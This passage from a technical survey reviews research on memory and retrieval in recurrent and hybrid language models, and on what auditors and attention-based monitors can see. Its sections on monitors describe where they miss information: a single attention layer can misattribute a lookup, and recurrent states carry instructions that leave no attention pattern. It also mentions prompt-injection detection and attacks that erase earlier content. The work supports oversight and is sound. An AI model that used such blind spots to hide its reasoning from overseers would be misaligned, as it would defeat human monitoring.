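Later work suggests that recall can fail for reasons other than the state being too small. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained very small recurrent models to recall values from a list of pairs. Models that could handle 32 pairs failed when they had to find just 4 pairs among distracting tokens. Even at 64 tokens, the shortest length tested, accuracy was no better than chance for several types of recurrent layer. If the state had been too small, 4 pairs should have been easier than 32.

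The researchers fixed this without changing the model by gradually increasing the distance between the pairs and the question during training, which raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with this schedule, compared with one of ten without it. They conclude that the distracting tokens interfered with the stored pairs because the models had too little practice at ignoring them. The models were tiny and the task artificial, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's memory by the size of its state. An operator has to test how well the particular model recalls the kind of material it will read.

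Recall is also much easier when the query comes before the text. In one of Jelassi and colleagues' tasks, a model had to find a short sequence in a text and write what followed it. On long texts, Mamba did poorly when the sequence was given after the text but perfectly when it was given before, because it then only had to keep the part that matched.

An operator may not be able to protect important content by telling the model beforehand to remember it. *When Less Memory Helps* (Park and Yang, 2026) tested this with lists of short fictional biographies. Naming the relevant person in advance made almost no difference to DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and several other models. It helped RWKV-7, but mainly because the name matched the later text. With the largest RWKV-7 model, an instruction to remember a person raised recall of that person by 46 percentage points, and an instruction to *ignore* the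 person still raised it by 35.

Training on 12,000 examples raised RWKV-7's recall of people named in advance from 8% to 97% on lists of 256 biographies. But telling the trained model to ignore someone still made it slightly more likely to recall that person. An instruction at the start of a prompt is therefore a poor way to control what a recurrent model keeps, at least without special training.

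### What goes missing first

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) examines which words are lost from a Mamba model's state. One Mamba model read a text, and a second tried to reproduce the text from the first model's final state. The researchers trained only the second model, so the states were those of an ordinary Mamba model.

With a 130-million-parameter model, the reconstruction was nearly perfect for texts of 4 tokens, scoring 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original. The score fell to 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better. Words near the beginning of a text were missing up to six times as often as words near the end.

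Numbers were lost more often than any other part of speech. The smallest model's reconstructions of news articles omitted 50.8% of them, and those of a model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7%. Losses were also above average for names of organisations, mathematical text and tweets in African American Vernacular English. Hossain and colleagues found that the types of words Mamba lost tended to be rarer in its training data, which may partly explain the losses.

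These losses are inconvenient for an auditor, who will often care about an amount, a date or the name of a company. The errors can also look plausible. In one example, the reconstruction had "57" where the original had "42", so a fluent reconstruction isn't proof of what was in the text. When a reconstruction fails, the state may still hold information that the second model didn't find.

A state can yield details that were never in the input. Park and Yang trained RWKV-7 to repeat some of the pixels of handwritten digits. When tested on pixels it had not been given, the model filled them in with an accuracy of 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5. A Transformer with the same training scored 0.50. The recurrent model had apparently stored the likely shape of the digit along with the pixels. In the Space Needle example, the model similarly supplied "Seattle" itself.

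Attacks can also cause loss. Le Mercier and colleagues found that some short inputs can make Mamba-based models lose earlier content.

### What an operator can log

The final state is an unreliable record of the text, so an operator who may have to explain a decision later should keep other records. The one that takes the least storage is the full input, meaning every token the model read, including system instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and its own earlier output. At four bytes per token, a session of 100,000 tokens takes 400 kilobytes. An auditor can rerun the model on this input to recover the state at any point, or leave out one document to see what changes.

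Rerunning takes time and may not reproduce every detail. When Wang and Reid repeated one of their experiments on Mamba-3, one of 728 trials changed from success to failure because of small numerical differences in the software. The log should therefore also record the exact model and software versions and the software's settings.

The other option is to save copies of the state at intervals. For Qwen3.5-4B, with its state of 49 MiB, one copy after every token of a 100,000-token session would take about 5 terabytes. Liu and colleagues note that SGLang, a program for running language models, saves one every 8,192 tokens by default, which comes to 12 copies or about 590 MiB. An auditor who wants the state at some other point can start from the last copy before it and rerun at most 8,191 tokens. (In a hybrid, this also requires the KV cache up to that point, and a Mamba layer needs the last few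 inputs to its convolution.)

Saving the state at fixed intervals suits software designed to reduce computation. For an audit, it would make more sense to save the state before each new document and before each important action. An auditor could then test what happens without a document using less computation, and apply a lens to the state the model had when it acted.

Liu and colleagues have also developed a method that stores a sample of the inputs to the recurrent layers and rebuilds the state from the most recent ones. It needs about a third to a half as much storage as SGLang's copies, and the models kept between 91% and 100% of their normal performance on average. But it leaves out much earlier inputs, on the assumption that the state retains little of them, so it is unsuitable for finding out whether an early document still had an influence.

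Saved states need the same protection as the text the model read. Hossain and colleagues recovered much of a short passage from the state alone, so deleting a confidential document from the log does not remove it from states saved after the model read it.

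## Hybrid models: what the remaining attention layers show and hide

In a hybrid, an overseer can still read attention patterns in some of the layers, a quarter of them in Qwen3.5 and a tenth in Granite 4.0-H. How useful those patterns are depends on what each kind of layer does. Researchers have mostly studied this with *retrieval* tasks, in which a model has to find one item in its prompt and repeat it.

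### Switching attention off

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in three hybrid models, the 51-billion-parameter Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in essays of up to 4,096 tokens, then asked for it in 100 prompts that varied the sentence's position and the length of the text. All three models scored 0% when all their attention heads were switched off while they wrote their answers. Putting the text and the question into the prompt twice, a technique meant to help recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval.

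When Michalak and Abreu kept only the 15% of Jamba's heads with the most concentrated attention, the model still found the sentence almost every time, and its MMLU score fell by only six points. Without any attention heads, the score fell by about 42 points.

Removing any large part of a network damages it, so experiments that remove layers need a control. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 0.48 to 0.21. Removing six random layers, all 18 recurrent layers, or 18 random layers had the same effect. A drop in benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a type of layer does.

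General damage probably doesn't explain the San Francisco result, because Jamba without attention lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of simpler language tests. A less drastic experiment also suggests that hybrids rely on attention to use distant text. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, then limited how far back one kind of layer could reach. Limiting the recurrent layers to about 2,000 tokens hardly affected predictions on long texts, while limiting the attention layers made them much worse.

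### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, attribute retrieval to two kinds of head. Suppose a prompt contains a list with one entry per line, including "scallops:84", and asks for the value of "scallops". A *gather head* collects the information from each line at a single token, usually the line break at the end of that line. In a later layer, an *aggregate head* at the last token of the prompt gives most of its weight to the line break for "scallops" and copies the information stored there.

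An overseer who reads the aggregate head's pattern will therefore find the largest weight on a line break. The pattern identifies the right line, but the weight on "84" itself may be close to zero.

Very few heads gather and aggregate information. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU, where a model must match its answer to one of four letters. Removing either of the two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Pure Mamba models also have gather and aggregate heads, but their implicit attention spreads onto neighbouring tokens, and they need more heads for the same task.

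Disabling nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, at the last token only and with every recurrent layer left intact, lowered its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%. Accuracy on tests that depend mainly on stored knowledge stayed at 70%. This is better evidence than removing whole layers, because the intervention was small and damaged one ability without damaging the other.

The same three researchers later built hybrids around such heads in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026). They kept the attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B that mattered most for looking up dictionary entries and trained recurrent heads to replace the others. Keeping ten of the 512 attention heads was enough to recover 95% of the original model's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks.

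They then took a version with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads and removed the heads one at a time. Accuracy on the dictionary task fell below 0.7 when they removed any one of 11 attention heads or 5 recurrent heads. The team had chosen the 20 attention heads for their role in retrieval, so this concentration is partly by design. The five recurrent heads are more surprising, because they show that retrieval still depended on the recurrent part of the model. Shrinking the recurrent state to an eighth of its original size also lowered accuracy on the task, from 99.3% to 90.0%.

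### Following one lookup through Qwen3.5

None of these experiments shows what recurrent layers contribute when a lookup succeeds. Zeng and colleagues examined this in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 with their dictionary task. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question like "What is the value of mango?" and the start of the answer. The model's next token should be "wood". They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats.

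To find where the lookup happens, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and let it choose among the eight values. It did no better than chance until they kept layer 19, an attention layer they call the *reader*. Its score then jumped to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the full model's performance.

The 24 recurrent layers form eight blocks of three, with an attention layer after each block. Zeng and colleagues ran their ablation and patching tests, which they call *removal* and *transplant*, on every block. The transplanted output came from a prompt that asked about another word in the same dictionary.

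Two blocks stood out. They call the first the *Encode block* and the fifth, just before the reader, the *Address block*.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Transplant produces the other word's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.00 | 0.83 | |
| Encode block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address block (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

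In the other two prompt formats, transplanting the Address block's output redirected the answer in 97% and 98% of cases, while transplanting any other block's output never did.

Removing the Encode block made accuracy on the lookup collapse, but it also ruined the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text, so the collapse is poor evidence that the block retrieves anything. When the researchers instead replaced the block with a fixed linear transformation, applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. For this task the block apparently only has to pass on which word is at each position.

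### How recurrent layers choose the entry

The Address block acts mainly on the reader's query, rather than on the keys of the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the block, then combined the queries from one run with the keys from the other. Normally, the reader gave the right entry about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. The ratio fell to about 4 with queries from the run without the block, but only to about 120 with keys from that run.

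This is enough to redirect the answer, as a small example shows. Suppose the reader's key is (3, 0) for "mango=wood" and (0, 3) for "cherry=steel". If the Address block's output leads to the query (1, 0), the scores are 3 and 0, and "mango=wood" gets 95% of the weight. If a transplant changes the query to (0, 1), "cherry=steel" gets 95% instead, although the dictionary and question in the prompt have not changed.

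The recurrent state determines which query the block helps to form, and it already holds the choice of entry before the model reaches the last token. The researchers let the model process everything except the last token, then replaced the states of the block's three layers with those from a prompt about another word. The model then processed the original last token and gave the other word's value in 99% of cases. When the researchers kept the original states and replaced only the block's input at the last token, the answer never changed.

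An overseer who reads the attention pattern in layer 19 can therefore see which entry the model fetched, but not how it chose that entry. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, researchers could trace the choice back through the patterns of earlier attention heads, but in Qwen3.5-9B the decisive step takes place in recurrent layers. If the model fetched "steel" when asked about "mango", the overseer could see the mistake in the pattern but would need patching or a method like DeltaTrace to find the cause.

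What researchers learn about this step in one model may help them understand it in others. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block of Granite 4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' internal values but changed neither model's weights. Accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.01 without a replacement and 0.28 with a replacement whose recurrent layers were switched off. Moving Granite 4.0-7B's blocks into Qwen3.5-9B worked much less well, perhaps because the two models divide the computation differently.

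### Why one attention layer is not enough for a monitor

Without its Address block, Qwen3.5-9B could still answer every question, even though the attention from the reader in layer 19 to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. It could do so because the attention layers at positions 23 and 27 found the entry. Someone monitoring only layer 19 would have concluded that the model had not used the entry its answer depended on.

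Despite this compensation, the model's preference for the right value over a wrong one fell by half, and accuracy dropped to 0.76 in the format that puts each value before its key. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite 4.0-1B lack this redundancy, and removing the block left them with accuracy between 0.00 and 0.13.

Granite 4.0-7B can mislead a monitor in the opposite way. It has two readers, in layers 25 and 35, each with its own Address block. When the researchers transplanted only the first block, the reader in layer 25 put 0.80 of its attention on the other word's entry. But the final answer changed in just 3% to 6% of cases, because the reader in layer 35 still looked up the original word. A monitor that relied on layer 25 would have named the wrong entry as the source.

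Both examples come from models that researchers had tampered with. In ordinary use the readers may nearly always agree, but no study seems to have measured how often they do. Until one does, a monitor should read every attention layer and not treat a low weight in one layer as evidence that the model ignored a passage. Transplants can show which heads control the answer, and an operator only has to run them once for each model and kind of task.

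### More readers in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests on six sizes of Qwen3.5. When a model had several Address blocks, they removed or transplanted all of them at once. The accuracies below appear to be averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Readers they guide | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
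| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, the first reader influences the later ones, so a single Address block can steer all three. The two largest models lack this link between readers. Different blocks guide different readers, and transplanting any one block does not redirect the answer.

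Redundancy doesn't simply increase with size. Qwen3.5-27B answered every question without its Address blocks, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, failed about two thirds of the time without its own. The largest hybrids have trillions of parameters, and these results are too irregular for us to predict how many readers they would have.

### Does attention do all the retrieving?

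In the hybrid models Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, recurrent layers determine what attention looks up, so both kinds of layer contribute to retrieval. Michalak and Abreu concluded from their experiments that hybrids completely separate the functions of the two kinds of layer, with retrieval belonging only to attention. That conclusion is false for at least these two models. Michalak and Abreu never removed the recurrent layers, so their experiments could show that retrieval needs attention, but not that recurrent layers contribute nothing to it.

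Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of labour in two-step questions. In one of their stories, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then use the name to find "garden". In the four hybrids they examined most closely, recurrent layers carried the name forward and an attention layer used it to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA hybrid, attention accounted for 95% of this lookup on one version of the task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers.

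Kale and colleagues also found some retrieval that no attention pattern could show. In these models, several recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. The researchers replaced the states of those layers with states from a prompt in which Alice was in the kitchen and Bob was in the garden. As a control, they used states from a matching prompt that kept both people in their original places. In four of seven hybrids, the replacement made "kitchen" more likely relative to "garden", by a factor of up to 2.7, which shows that the late recurrent layers in those models had retrieved Alice's location from their own states.

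This effect was too weak to change the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" far ahead. If the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" were 1 to 50, a factor of 2.7 would raise them only to about 1 to 19. When the researchers skipped that layer's update at the last token, the exchange raised the share of stories with "kitchen" as the top answer by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1 to 11 points in the other three models.

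It's hard to predict which hybrids do this. NVIDIA made Nemotron Nano 9B v2 by shrinking a 12-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model shows the effect but the original does not. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the stories used numbers instead of places.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the separation claim. In the hybrids and retrieval tasks tested so far, attention layers do most of the exact lookups, and recurrent layers can't take over when the attention layers are removed. An overseer who wants to know which list entry a model copied should therefore look at the attention layers first. But most of these tasks use short dictionaries or generated stories, and even there researchers can't always tell how a model finds its answer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that nearly half of the predictions of RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0-H 1B didn't fit any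 of three known retrieval mechanisms.

### Instructions can take the recurrent route

Attention and recurrent layers seem to divide the work differently when a model has to follow an instruction instead of finding a fact. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a context, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before the models read the question. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy.

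| Task | Both kept | Only the KV cache | Only the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value stored under a key | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the language the context demands | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The model needed the KV cache to look up a value and the recurrent state to follow the instruction about which language to answer in. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the required language in English 90% of the time when asked, but it almost never used that language in its answer.

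Deleting half of a model's memory never happens in normal use, which might explain some of these failures. The researchers therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts had different dictionaries and called for answers in different languages. In every trial, Qwen3.5-4B gave the value from the first context's dictionary in the language of the second context.

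Deleting a sentence's entries from the KV cache is a weaker test on a hybrid than on a Transformer, because the hybrid may still follow the sentence if its recurrent state carries the effect. Rerunning the whole text without the sentence is a safer test.

Attention can still show that a model has followed an instruction. Attention Tracker detected successful prompt injections in the hybrid Qwen3.6 from its attention layers alone. This is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' result, because an attention head may shift towards an instruction that takes effect mainly through the recurrent state. They tested only harmless instructions about language and persona, so the route that injected instructions take is unknown. Which part of the model carries an instruction also varies between models. Falcon-H1-34B, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer, adopted a persona more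 often from the KV cache alone than from the recurrent state alone.

Anyone who repeats such experiments should first check that the software uses the state they insert. Afendulev and colleagues warn that many public programs for hybrid models silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they process several tokens at once. The model then runs as if it had read nothing, so its recurrent layers look useless.

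Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about documents that averaged 84,000 tokens. The model answered 30.2% correctly in normal use, 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the document to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. With attention alone, it kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, but 46% when it did not. Attention patterns therefore probably leave out more when a model has to infer the answer, and a reviewer can't check such answers by searching the document.

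Developers may have a reason to make hybrid models depend more on their recurrent state. Lee and colleagues added a training step that hides the earlier text from the attention layers, which forces the model to rely on its recurrent state. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also made the model better at using information that reaches it only through recurrent layers, where an overseer has no attention pattern to read.
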